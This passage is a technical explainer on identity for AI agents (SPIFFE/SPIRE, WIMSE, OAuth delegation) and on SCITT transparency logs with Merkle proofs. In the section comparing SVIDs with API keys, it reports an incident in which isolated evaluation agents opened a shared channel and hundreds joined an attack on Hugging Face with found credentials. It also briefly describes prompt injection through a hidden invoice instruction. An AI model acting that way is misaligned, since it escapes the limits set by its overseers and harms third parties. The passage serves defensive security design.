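Federation gives the bank a verified name for the program, but the bank still has to decide what the program may do. A recent dispute between Amazon and Meta shows how organisations manage without a verified name. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's terms ask agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests, which any program could include or leave out.

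### How SPIRE issues an SVID to the invoice agent

SPIRE (the SPIFFE Runtime Environment) is the main implementation of SPIFFE and is open source. A central SPIRE server holds the trust domain's signing keys. Each machine runs a helper program called an agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. Suppose the company runs its containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers across many machines. An administrator first adds a registration entry to the SPIRE server.

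| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | spiffe://pay.example/finance/invoice-agent | The name to issue |
| Parent ID | spiffe://pay.example/nodes/payment-servers | The machines on which the name may appear |
| Selector | k8s:ns:finance | The container is in the cluster's "finance" section |
| Selector | k8s:sa:invoice-agent | It runs under the "invoice-agent" service account |
| Selector | k8s:container-image:…@sha256:9c41… | It runs exactly the approved image |
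| Lifetime | 3,600 seconds | How long each certificate is valid |

A selector is a fact about a process that SPIRE can check for itself. A process must match every selector in an entry to receive that entry's SVID.

1. The virtual machine starts, and its SPIRE agent contacts the server and proves which machine it is on. This step is node attestation. In Amazon's cloud, the proof can be a document that Amazon signs for each machine. A physical server can use its security chip.
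2. The server gives the SPIRE agent an SVID of its own and the entries that apply to this machine. For each entry, the SPIRE agent generates a key pair and has the server sign a certificate.
3. At 08:00 the invoice agent starts and connects to the Workload API. This begins workload attestation. The operating system's kernel reports the caller's process number, and the SPIRE agent asks Kubernetes which container that process belongs to, under which account and from which image.
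4. The facts match all three selectors, so the SPIRE agent hands over the certificate, its private key and the trust bundle.
5. The SPIRE agent renews the certificate roughly halfway through its lifetime, without a restart and without anybody's involvement.

SPIRE's X.509-SVIDs last one hour by default, so the certificate used for the 14:02 payment was at most about half an hour old and had expired by about 15:00.

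The selectors determine how much a verifier can infer from a workload's SPIFFE ID. If a developer starts the unreviewed "hotfix" build in the same section of the cluster and under the same account, the first two selectors match, and only the image selector stops it from receiving the invoice agent's SVID. But a team that includes an image digest in the entry must update it at every release. SPIRE doesn't require the digest, so a busy team may well leave it out.

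Even careful selectors depend on the machine that reports the facts. Someone with full control of the server can make any process look like the invoice agent to SPIRE. Hardware evidence makes this harder, but SPIRE does not require it. Its node attestation also accepts a one-time code that an administrator copies onto the machine. An outsider can therefore tell from an SVID that a program passed the issuer's checks, but not which checks those were. The supplier's expert would have to ask for the registration entry as it stood on the day of the payment.

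### SVIDs compared with static API keys

Many agents authenticate with a static API key instead, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and the customer's program sends with every request. *IETF AIMS*, an IAMDevBox blog post on agent authentication, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Of these servers, 53 per cent relied on static API keys, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access. The figures cover published server code, not traffic, so they may overstate or understate how much large companies use each method.

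| | Static API key | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The account that received the key | One kind of program | One kind of program |
| Usual lifetime | Until someone withdraws it | An hour (SPIRE's default) | Five minutes (SPIRE's default) |
| What a thief needs | A copy of the string | The private key | A copy of the token, for use with one recipient |
| How it gets replaced | By hand | Automatically | Automatically |

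If five of the company's programs share one key to the payment service, the service's log shows the same customer for all of them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they convey no identity, tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace.

Agents can easily share a credential that works for whoever holds it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident that occurred during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations and was investigated by the evaluation group METR. About 1,200 agents meant to run in isolation set up a communication channel, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. Certificates with separate private keys would have been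 harder to share, but an agent that can read a program's memory could take the key too.

Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the language model never have access to credentials. The program around the model attaches them after the model has chosen an action. So an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can't get the model to print a key, but can still get it to choose a bad payment, which the program will send under the agent's genuine SVID.

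Companies can't drop API keys for outside services that accept nothing else. Some providers now offer workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges a short-lived token from its own platform for one from the provider. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, lists OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Snowflake's documentation for this feature. At the Vienna meeting, a chair remarked that the three existing implementations differed, so a company has to set up each one separately.

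### WIMSE: workload identity at the IETF

SPIFFE comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. The IETF's counterpart is the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group, which works out how to use SPIFFE, JWTs and OAuth together. Its charter, reproduced in Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, limits the group's work to running programs. It excludes supply-chain management and bills of materials but calls for collaboration with the RATS and SCITT groups.

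WIMSE's identifier is a URI that names a workload within a trust domain, and a SPIFFE ID is one kind of it. The group's most useful addition concerns proxies. Load balancers interfere with mutual TLS, as they do with attested connections, because the payment service sees the load balancer's certificate instead of the invoice agent's. A JWT-SVID passes through the load balancer, but anyone who steals it can replay it.

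WIMSE fixes this with two linked tokens. The Workload Identity Token (WIT) is a signed statement that ties the agent's name to its public key, and SPIFFE has adopted it as a third kind of SVID. For each request, the agent also signs a short-lived Workload Proof Token with the matching private key. The proof contains the recipient's name, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the WIT. A thief who copies both tokens can use them only with that recipient and only until the proof expires, and the payment service can reject a proof whose number it has already received.

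The claims that Kasselman and colleagues list for the proof token do not include a digest of the request's body, so a malicious proxy might be able to change the account number in the order without invalidating the token. The group's alternative, based on a general standard for signing web requests, makes the agent sign a digest of the content, so any change to the order invalidates the signature. This looks like the better choice for payments. The signed order is also worth keeping in case of a dispute, because the company's identity system assigned the signing key to the invoice agent.

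The IETF's workload identity standards were still unfinished in June 2026, when *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven working-group drafts and no RFC. Under its charter, the working group was due to send the token standard to the IETF's leadership in March 2025.

| Draft | Subject | Last known state |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Practices | How workloads get credentials today | With the area director for review, July 2026 |
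| Workload Credentials | The WIT and the matching certificate | Working-group last call, July 2026 |
| HTTP Signatures | Signing whole web requests | Working-group last call, September 2026 |
| Workload Proof Token | Proof of the key behind a WIT | Version 2 under discussion, September 2026 |
| Mutual TLS | Certificates at connection time | Stable; close to last call, July 2026 |
| Identifier | The form of workload names | Authors asked for last call, July 2026 |
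| Architecture | Terms and threats | Authors asked for last call, July 2026 |

The September entries come from the index of the WIMSE mailing list (2026).

### A framework for agents built from existing standards

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies these parts to AI agents. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The last individual version, 03, is dated 6 July 2026. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with a working-group draft named "aims", for Agent Identity Management System.

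The draft defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly queries a language model and calls tools until a stopping condition is met. It divides agent identification into layers, each relying on the ones below.

| Layer | Existing standards | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | WIMSE identifier or SPIFFE ID | Exactly one name |
| Credentials | SVIDs and WITs | Short-lived, with a stated expiry |
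| Provisioning | SPIFFE implementations such as SPIRE | Issued after checks on the program and its surroundings |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS, proof tokens, signed requests | Proof of the name to the payment service |
| Authorization | OAuth | Permission to pay, on behalf of a named employee |
| Monitoring | OpenID's Shared Signals Framework | Warnings that lead services to withdraw access |

In OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token that states what the holder may do. The draft puts the agent's identity in the token's client_id claim and the user's identity in sub, so the payment service can see both. Shared signals notify services of changes after the token is issued. If the security team discovers at 13:50 that someone has tampered with the agent, it can notify every subscribed service, and each service that receives the notice must stop relying on tokens and decisions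 that are no longer valid. Without the notice, the agent could keep making payments until its token expired.

Under the draft, a click on "approve" in the agent's own window does not authorise anything by itself, because the agent's software controls the window. The authorization server has to obtain the approval, for example through a notification on the employee's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task.

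The first version, from March 2026, had a separate attestation layer between credentials and provisioning. Version 03 folds that layer into provisioning and replaces the term "attestation" with "posture assessment". The inputs to this assessment may include TEE evidence, build provenance or an operator's own assertion, but version 03 requires none of them. Although this lets companies use the infrastructure they already have, two compliant agents may have passed very different checks.

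Yaron Sheffer, an author of several WIMSE drafts, supported the work at the June meeting but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He mainly objected that the draft did not settle whether the WIMSE parts could handle a tool call on their own or needed OAuth for critical steps. Companies building the system today have to decide this for themselves, and may decide differently.

### Whether an agent is just another workload

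The framework treats agents as software that existing tools can name and authorise. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by the framework's co-author Jeff Lombardo, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, and complains that each new proposal for agent identity reinvents token formats from scratch. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the larger camp among those who advised NIST also preferred to build on existing standards.

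At the Vienna meeting, one engineer objected that the draft "conflates definition", and another asked for it to separate "agent" from "workload". A third did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that has only a client name and a secret counts as one. Outside the IETF, the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, found that its risk framework for people did not carry over to agents, which can exist for seconds and can be copied at scale. It also warned of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its permissions stay the same.

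These objections contain several separate problems, and existing tools handle some of them much better than others.

OAuth largely solves the problem of one agent acting for many users. If forty employees use an invoice agent, each can have a separate token with a different sub claim, whatever the agent's SPIFFE ID.

Telling forty sessions of the agent apart is harder. WIMSE defines a workload as software that may have several running instances, so one name can cover all of them. The company could create a separate SPIFFE ID for each session, but SPIRE identifies callers by process, so it can't distinguish forty sessions inside one process. Those sessions also share memory, so each could use another's credentials anyway. A company can avoid this by running every session in its own container. The view that agents are workloads then holds, but the company needs many more containers and registration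 entries. Platforms that put many sessions into one process need another way to tell them apart.

A change of model or prompt is the least settled case. If the invoice agent loads its model from a separate file, or calls a provider's model over the internet, the company can switch models without changing the container image. The selectors still match, so SPIRE renews the SVID. The draft lets an issuer examine configuration at each renewal, so an issuer that checks the model might notice the switch within half an hour, but the draft doesn't require that check.

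Three individual drafts try to fill these gaps.

| Draft | Problem it addresses | What it adds | Who vouches | Stated expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Liu | Which person or department stands behind the agent | A credential with two identities | The identity server, after the owner signs | 1 September 2026 |
| McGuinness | Which session acted, and with which model | Claims about the agent instance | An "agent attester", often the platform | 5 January 2027 |
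| Carleton | Many agents per customer, all sharing one key | A signed grant for each agent | The platform, with one issuer per customer | 4 February 2027 |

Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, start with an ordinary WIMSE arrangement. A local proxy collects attestation evidence about the agent and passes on its request, and an identity server issues the credential. They add the signature of an owner, such as the head of finance, so that the credential names both. The owner can sign in three ways:

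- The agent asks the owner to sign the request before submitting it, perhaps with a hardware key on the same computer. A rogue agent could talk the owner into signing something harmful.
- The owner sits between the proxy and the server as a gateway. Anyone who compromises the owner can then forge approvals for every agent behind it.
- The server pauses and sends a challenge directly to the owner, which keeps the approval separate from the agent's own request.

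This approach suits an agent that belongs to one department, because the owner signs when the server issues the credential. An agent that serves forty employees would need forty such credentials, or one that names only the company. The draft mentions the token profile by Messous and colleagues as a possible format for the attestation evidence.

A platform usually registers once with an authorization server and runs many agents under a single client_id, so tool servers cannot tell the agents apart. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) requires each agent to present evidence with a unique agent_instance_id, which must stay the same throughout the session, even if the agent's keys change. The authorization server copies this ID into the access token. Evidence is compulsory for platforms that register for the profile, since an agent could otherwise leave it out and pass for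 an ordinary client.

An optional claim, agent_model, names the main model. If the platform changes that model, it must issue fresh evidence before the agent can get new tokens. But the claim describes the configuration, not each operation, so a smaller model could read the invoice while the token named the large one. A token renewed without fresh evidence also keeps the model name recorded at the start. None of the profile's four claims covers the system prompt, so a company could instruct its agent to skip the account check and nothing in the token would change.

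The value of an instance ID depends on who issues it. McGuinness distinguishes platforms that vouch for their own agents, platforms that include hardware evidence, and independent attesters, and forbids the first kind from claiming to be either of the others. In the invoice case the company is the platform, so its statements about its own sessions would give the supplier little assurance.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why shared keys persist on large platforms. The employee who creates an agent is rarely allowed to set up credentials at the services the agent will use, so everyone ends up sharing one key. Under the proposal, a customer's administrator tells each service once to trust the platform's issuer for that customer. The service then accepts agents it has never seen, and maps properties such as "member of the finance group" to permissions it chooses. To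 retire an agent, the platform stops signing grants for that agent. In the draft's example, a grant lasts five minutes. If the service's access tokens lasted ten, a retired agent could act for at most fifteen minutes more. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as exploratory and not the company's position. The draft does not cover agents that act for a user, as the invoice agent does.

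### A delegation chain from an employee to the bank

Suppose Marta in accounts payable asks the invoice agent to settle the day's invoices. The agent starts a sub-agent to make the payments, and the sub-agent calls the bank's API directly. With the framework and McGuinness's profile in place, the chain would work as follows.

1. The agent sends Marta's browser to the company's authorization server. She signs in with a passkey and approves payments of up to 5,000 euros. The server returns a one-time code.
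2. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, proving its own identity with its SVID and its session with instance evidence.
3. The sub-agent, which has its own SVID and its own instance ID, swaps the agent's token for a narrower one that covers payments only. OAuth calls this token exchange.
4. The bank has its own authorization server, which doesn't accept the company's tokens. The sub-agent therefore obtains a signed grant from the company's server, presents it to the bank's server and receives the bank's access token.
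5. The sub-agent signs the payment order and sends it with that token.

After step 3, the part of the token that records the chain would look like this.

```
{
  "sub":       "marta@pay.example",
  "client_id": "invoice-platform",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://pay.example/instances/pay-77",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://pay.example/instances/inv-31"
    }
  }
}
```

The "act" claim identifies the payment sub-agent as the current actor, and the entry nested inside the claim identifies the agent that started the sub-agent. Under OAuth's token-exchange standard, the receiver may base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the bank could not refuse a payment just because inv-31 appears in the chain, but an investigator could follow the entries back.

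| Link | Credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta to the agent | Passkey login and OAuth approval | Marta signed in and approved this access | Whether she saw any particular invoice |
| The agent's identity | SVID | A program that passed the company's checks held this name | Which session, model or prompt |
| The agent's session | Instance ID in the token | The attester assigned this ID to this session | Whether the attester's records are honest |
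| The agent to the sub-agent | Token exchange with nested "act" entries | The sub-agent's permission derives from the agent's | What the agent told the sub-agent to do |
| The company to the bank | Signed grant | The company's server vouches for the request | Whether Marta may act for the company, unless the bank has a rule |
| The sub-agent to the bank's API | The bank's token and the signed order | The holder of this key sent exactly this order | Whether the account number matches the invoice |

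The chain is complete only if every implementation adds its entry. At the Vienna meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the first agent. With token exchange, a compromised agent can't hide by starting sub-agents, because its entry stays in all their tokens. But McGuinness defines no extra rules for chains that cross into another organisation, so the bank's token might name Marta and the sub-agent but omit inv-31, or name only the company.

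The other weakness is that a permission can be broader than the payment it was meant for. Marta approved payments up to 5,000 euros, so an order for 4,800 euros to the wrong account is within the limit. The standards offer partial remedies, such as transaction tokens, which services can pass along inside one trust domain in place of the broader access token. These tokens can lock in details such as the amount. In early September, participants on the WIMSE mailing list were still discussing how to tie an OAuth permission to the exact arguments of a tool call. Public services have the same gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that a World Bank specialist rated the means of confirming that an agent is authorized to take a specific action as still "to be built".

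By the time the supplier complains, every certificate and token in this chain has expired. The bank may still have the signed order and its own log. The rest of the proof is in the company's SPIRE server and authorization server, which record the names and tokens they issue and when. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident but don't specify how, so unless the company adds its own mechanism, it could edit those records as easily as the agent's log.

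## Transparency logs: how SCITT registers and proves statements

The company can make its audit records tamper-evident by putting them, or at least their digests, in a transparency log, a list that the operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without leaving evidence. SCITT defines such logs for any kind of signed statement. Its design comes from the logs that protect web certificates.

### Certificate Transparency

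A browser accepts a website's certificate if any certificate authority the browser trusts has signed it. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains, and someone used it to spy on internet users in Iran. Google had no routine way to discover the certificate. Its engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF first published in 2013.

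1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate soon, usually within 24 hours.
3. The browser refuses a certificate that lacks timestamps from logs it recognises. Chrome has applied this rule to new certificates since 2018.
4. Domain owners, or services they hire, read the logs and look for certificates that they never ordered.

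A dishonest authority can still sign a false certificate, but the browser will reject it unless the authority also sends it to logs where the real owner can find it.

Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT as a generalisation of this system. The certificate authority corresponds to SCITT's issuer, the certificate to a signed statement, and the log to a transparency service. SCITT is stricter in that its services must register a statement before they release the receipt. A receipt therefore proves inclusion, whereas a certificate log's timestamp is only a promise to include the certificate.

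### An eight-entry log, checked by hand

Both systems can store their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of digests that takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 7 is the company's signed statement about the 4,800-euro payment. The operator computes a digest for each entry, then a digest for each pair of digests, and so on until only one remains, the root. The documentation of a Go library on pkg.go.dev gives the formulas, in which ‖ means "followed by":

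leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The leading byte prevents anyone from passing off a node as an entry. SHA-256 is hard to compute by hand, so the tree below uses a toy rule: each node is the last two digits of 3 × its left child + 7 × its right child + 1.

```
                     26
            /                 \
          19                   24
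        /    \               /    \
      52      66           70      59
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    12  45  78  33       60  27  84  58
entry 0   1   2   3        4   5   6   7
```

To prove that entry 7 is in the log, the operator provides the sibling hashes 84, 70 and 19, one for each level on the way up the tree. The supplier already has the statement, whose leaf hash is 58, and combines that hash with each sibling in turn.

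| Combine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 6 with entry 7 | 3 × 84 + 7 × 58 + 1 = 659 | 59 |
| Entries 4–5 with entries 6–7 | 3 × 70 + 7 × 59 + 1 = 624 | 24 |
| Entries 0–3 with entries 4–7 | 3 × 19 + 7 × 24 + 1 = 226 | 26 |

The result matches the root that the operator signed. Suppose the company replaces the statement with one that gives a different account number, and the leaf hash becomes 61. The same three steps give 80, 71 and 55, so the check fails. With the toy rule, a cheat could easily find other siblings that lead back to 26, but with SHA-256 this is infeasible.

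The sample receipt in RFC 9943 is also for the last of eight entries. It gives the log's size (8), the entry's position (7) and three digests, beginning c561d333, 75f177fd and 0bdaaed3, in place of 84, 70 and 19.

A proof in a log with n entries needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one.

| Entries in the log | Digests in the longest proof | Size of those digests |
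|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes |

Some proofs are shorter. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, RFC 9942, June 2026) gives the example of the ninth entry in a log of nine, whose proof needs one digest because the entry sits directly below the root.

### Proving that a log has only grown

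An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in a particular state of the log. A consistency proof shows that a larger state of the log begins with exactly the entries of a smaller one.

Suppose a ninth entry arrives with a leaf hash of 42. The new root combines the old root, 26, with the new leaf: 3 × 26 + 7 × 42 + 1 = 373, and the last two digits give 73. The operator announces 73 and supplies 42 as proof. A supplier who kept the old root repeats the sum, gets 73, and knows that the first eight entries are unchanged. If the company had rewritten entry 7, the root of the first eight entries would be 55 and the new root would be 60, which would not match the supplier's 73.

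Larger jumps in log size need only a few more digests. In an example by Steele and colleagues, six digests prove that a log of 104 entries is consistent with its earlier version of 20 entries. But the method only works for someone who kept an old root, so a newcomer has nothing to compare the new root with.

### From signed statement to receipt

In RFC 9943, an issuer signs a statement and a client, which may be a different party, submits it to a transparency service. The service registers the statement, relying parties act on it, and auditors re-check the log.

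The company signs its record of the payment in a COSE envelope, which SCITT calls a signed statement. Label 15 of the protected header holds the issuer and the subject. Each issuer chooses the subject freely, and SCITT does not require issuers to agree on one. If the company and its bank both used the same payment reference as the subject, anyone with access to the log could collect their statements and compare them.

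The service must authenticate the issuer, verify the signature against its list of trusted roots and confirm that the required headers are present. The payload may be encrypted, and one log can contain build provenance, test reports and payment records.

An operator may add its own conditions to the registration policy, such as requiring every issuer to hold a certificate from a recognised accounting body, or it may add none. Either way, it must register the policy and the list of trusted roots as signed statements in the log, and apply the latest version. If the operator drops the accounting rule in May, an auditor can replay an April entry under the April policy and a June entry under the June policy, and can see where the change happened. No earlier policy exists to check the first one, so a service may start with a preconfigured policy, accept its first policy statement unchecked, or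 use a separate administrative interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that rely only on registration, because auditors can follow those without special knowledge of the software.

After adding the statement to its log, the service returns a receipt, which is itself a signed COSE message. Code written for earlier drafts of the specification may use different numbers for the receipt's fields.

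| Field | Label | Content in the eight-entry example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature algorithm | 1 | ES256 |
| Key identifier | 4 | Which of the service's keys signed |
| Issuer and subject | 15 | The service's name and the statement's subject |
| Type of log | 395 | 1, meaning a Merkle tree with SHA-256 |
| Proofs (unprotected) | 396 | Size 8, position 7, three digests |
| Payload | none | Empty |

The service signs the root but leaves it out of the receipt, so the payload is empty. A program therefore has to compute the root from the proof before it can check the signature. If the receipt included the root, a careless program might verify the signature without checking that the three digests lead to that root.

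The sample receipt also has no date. RFC 9943 mentions a registration time, but no required field contains it. The supplier needs that time to tell whether the company registered its statement on the day of the payment or after the complaint. A service can include the time, and a careful buyer would insist on it.

The client creates a transparent statement by putting the receipt into the signed statement's unprotected header under label 394, which leaves the company's signature valid. The supplier can then verify the statement and receipt offline, using only the keys it trusts. It must trust the issuer of at least one receipt. RFC 9943 lets the supplier skip checking the company's signature and rely on the service's check, but there is little reason to do so in a dispute.

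Under RFC 9943, each statement has one issuer, so only the company vouches for its record. At the Vienna meeting in July 2026, Amaury Chamayou of Microsoft and Yogesh Deshpande of Arm proposed joint statements, in which several parties sign one payload and the service checks every signature (IETF 2026 slides). If the proposal were adopted and the bank signed alongside the company, the amount and the account number would no longer depend on the company alone.

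### Registering a digest instead of the record

A company that wants to keep bank details from the log operator can register a hash envelope, which holds a signed digest of the record. IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope*, which became RFC 9995 on 13 July 2026, assigns label 258 to the name of the hash function, which is required, and labels 259 and 260 to the original record's type and location, which are optional.

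The digest can still reveal part of a record. Someone who knows everything in the record except a ten-digit account number can find the number by hashing all ten billion possibilities, which takes a graphics card seconds. Including a long random value in the record prevents this. The issuer and subject also remain readable, and the receipt reveals how many entries the log had. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only data breach notices, where each receipt discloses the number of earlier breaches.

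The company might also lose the original, or claim to have lost it. The log then proves that the company signed some record of the payment, but not what the record contained. The supplier avoids this by getting a copy with the receipt at the time of payment.

### The HTTP interface

RFC 9943 does not specify how clients communicate with a service. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), known as SCRAPI, defines how to do this with ordinary web requests.

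| Request | Purpose | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| GET /.well-known/scitt-keys | Fetch the keys that verify receipts | A set of keys |
| POST /entries | Submit a signed statement | 201 with a receipt, 202 with an address to check later, or 400 with the reason for refusal |
| GET /entries/{id} | Fetch the receipt, now or years later | 200 with a receipt, 204 if registration is still running, 404 if there is none |

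A client can easily mistake a 202 response for successful registration. If registration later fails, the address returns 404, and a company that never checks it won't know that its records have a gap. The draft therefore requires clients that need to detect lost registrations to confirm that a receipt exists.

Verifying an old receipt requires the public key that was current when the service issued it. A service should keep its retired public keys available for as long as anyone may need them, but the draft also requires whoever holds a receipt to keep the key. If the service is still running, a client can ask it for a fresh receipt for the same entry under a current key.

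The IETF's leadership approved SCRAPI as a Proposed Standard at the end of June 2026. On 23 November it was still with the RFC Editor for its first edit, according to the IETF's list of SCITT documents.

### Three types of log

A receipt names its log type because the proofs differ from one type to another.

| Type | Label 395 | How it works | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC9162_SHA256 | 1 | The single tree described above | Part of RFC 9942 |
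| CCF_LEDGER_SHA256 | 2 (requested) | A tree kept by a group of machines running in TEEs | Version 06, with a decision by the IETF's leadership scheduled for 17 December |
| MMR_SHA256 | 3 (requested) | A row of complete trees that merge as the log grows | Working-group draft, version 00 |

CCF is the Confidential Consortium Framework, an open-source system from Microsoft. *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes leaves with three parts: a digest of the whole internal transaction, evidence that the machines have agreed on it, and the digest of the signed statement. The first two parts let a machine save an entry before the group commits it, but the service issues a receipt only after the commit. The TEEs apply the registration policy and hold the signing key, so an operator who controls the host should be unable to forge a receipt. The SCITT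 document list records two intellectual-property disclosures against this draft, which a company might want to read before building on it.

A Merkle Mountain Range keeps several complete trees side by side. Five entries form a tree of four and a tree of one. When three more arrive, the trees merge into one tree of eight. In *COSE Receipts for MMRs* (Bryce, 2026), each proof leads to the top of the entry's own tree. When that tree merges into a larger one, its top stays unchanged beneath the new top, so the operator can extend an old proof instead of replacing it. Jon Geater, who presented the format in Vienna, listed fast additions, easy copying for auditors and no need for special hardware among its advantages. The June version supports only SHA-256, and Bryce wants it to support other hash functions too.

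Deployment has not followed the order of standardisation. The November 2025 minutes (IETF, 2025) list two deployed implementations of COSE receipts, DataTrails' and Microsoft's, and record no known deployment of the RFC 9162 type. By July 2026, Action State Group was running a live log of that type. At a hackathon before the Vienna meeting, Action State Group and Microsoft registered the same signed statement on that log and on a CCF service, and independent programs verified both receipts. The test did not use the hash envelope.

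### False, missing and late statements

Birkholz and colleagues are open about what registration leaves undone. Like a signature, it doesn't make a false statement true.

The company can also register a new statement later under the same issuer and subject, which is how SCITT expects issuers to correct mistakes. Suppose the first statement lists the account ending 3317 as the one that received the money, and a second, registered after the complaint, lists the account number the supplier claims to have sent. A relying party that reads only the latest entry would believe the second. An investigator with access to the log sees both and their order, which the company's private log would not have guaranteed.

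Missing statements are harder to notice. An issuer may refuse to register, or register only some of what it signs. If the agent makes 300 payments in a month and the company registers 299, every proof in the log still verifies. A basic Merkle tree can efficiently prove that an entry is present, but not that one is absent. Birkholz and colleagues tell relying parties not to accept statements for which they can find no receipt from a service they trust. That rule works when the relying party can still refuse. For example, a payment service could hold the money until the agent's authorisation has a receipt. A supplier who learns of a payment weeks later can no longer block it, but can ask for the receipt at once next time.

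Issuers can also register statements late. Statements may enter the log in a different order from the one in which they were signed, unless the service's policy rules that out. The company could write its record after the complaint, date it 17 March and register it in April. The record's position in the log would show that it came after the other entries from March. Without those entries or a time in the receipt, the supplier would have only the company's date. The SCRAPI draft suggests that issuers who need an independent date include a third-party timestamp in the data they sign. This limits backdating, since the timestamp proves that the timestamped data existed by then.

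### Testing the claim of non-equivocation

SCITT's strongest guarantee is non-equivocation, which means everyone with access to the log sees the same entries in the same order. RFC 9943 requires every log type to support this property, but a receipt alone doesn't establish it.

If the company runs the log itself, or has the operator's help, it can keep two versions that differ only in entry 7. Their roots are 26 and 55, and the operator signs both. The company gives its auditor a receipt from one version and the supplier a receipt from the other. Each works through three digests, checks the signature and finds nothing wrong, because the right key signed both roots. Offline verification makes receipts convenient, but it cannot detect the second version.

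An auditor who reads one branch of a forked log from beginning to end finds a consistent log. Birkholz and colleagues write that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency, but this is true only if the auditor sees the version the victim saw, or if the two compare their records.

No consistency proof can lead from both root 26 and root 55 to the same later root, so an operator that has forked its log must permanently prevent the two audiences from comparing roots. The receipt format makes a fork slightly harder to prove, because the service's signature covers the root but not the log's size, which is in the unprotected header. The operator could therefore claim that the two roots come from different moments in one log's growth. The supplier can then ask for a consistency proof between them, which an honest operator could produce but this one could not.

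SCRAPI, the standard interface for SCITT, requires operations for keys, registration and receipts, but none of them returns the log's latest root, its entries or a consistency proof. The IETF's specification for Certificate Transparency 2.0 defines client messages for all three. A SCITT service may provide the same data, but SCRAPI doesn't define how, so a tool that audits one service may not work with another.

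### Witnesses and other defences against a fork

Witnesses automate the comparison. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one and adds its own signature only if the proof holds. The supplier accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness doesn't read the entries, so witnessing takes few resources and reveals little about the log's contents.

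How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Let there be n witnesses, of which f are dishonest, and let relying parties require k signatures. An honest witness signs only one branch of a fork, while a dishonest one may sign both, so two branches can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures between them. They need 2k. A fork is therefore impossible if

2k > n + f.

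With five witnesses and a threshold of four, a fork fails even if two witnesses are dishonest. With a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough to make a fork possible. This assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses.

RFC 9943 does not require witnesses, but the web's certificate system is moving towards them. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a new kind of certificate, defines a "cosigner" that signs views of a certificate authority's log to assert that the log operates correctly.

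One of SCITT's two partial substitutes is for the company to register the same statement with two unrelated services and attach both receipts, as the hackathon teams did. If the supplier checks both receipts, both operators would have to cheat to deceive it, but RFC 9943 lets a relying party stop after one.

CCF relies on hardware instead. While its TEEs are secure, the operator cannot sign a second branch. The draft acknowledges that an attacker who breaks them, as happened in the physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors, may produce divergent branches. The operator is also allowed to start a successor network from the old log after most of its machines fail, and a dishonest operator could start from an earlier point and drop the latest entries. Birkholz and colleagues advise clients to check that the successor's log contains the entries behind their newest receipts. To do so, the supplier,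 who may hold a single receipt from March, would have to know that a successor exists.

A similar problem arises when a service's signing key is stolen, because RFC 9943 allows the service to roll its history back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. A client whose entry disappears cannot tell an honest recovery from a dishonest truncation. The client's best protection is to keep the original statement and receipt, so that it can register the statement again and show that the service once accepted it.

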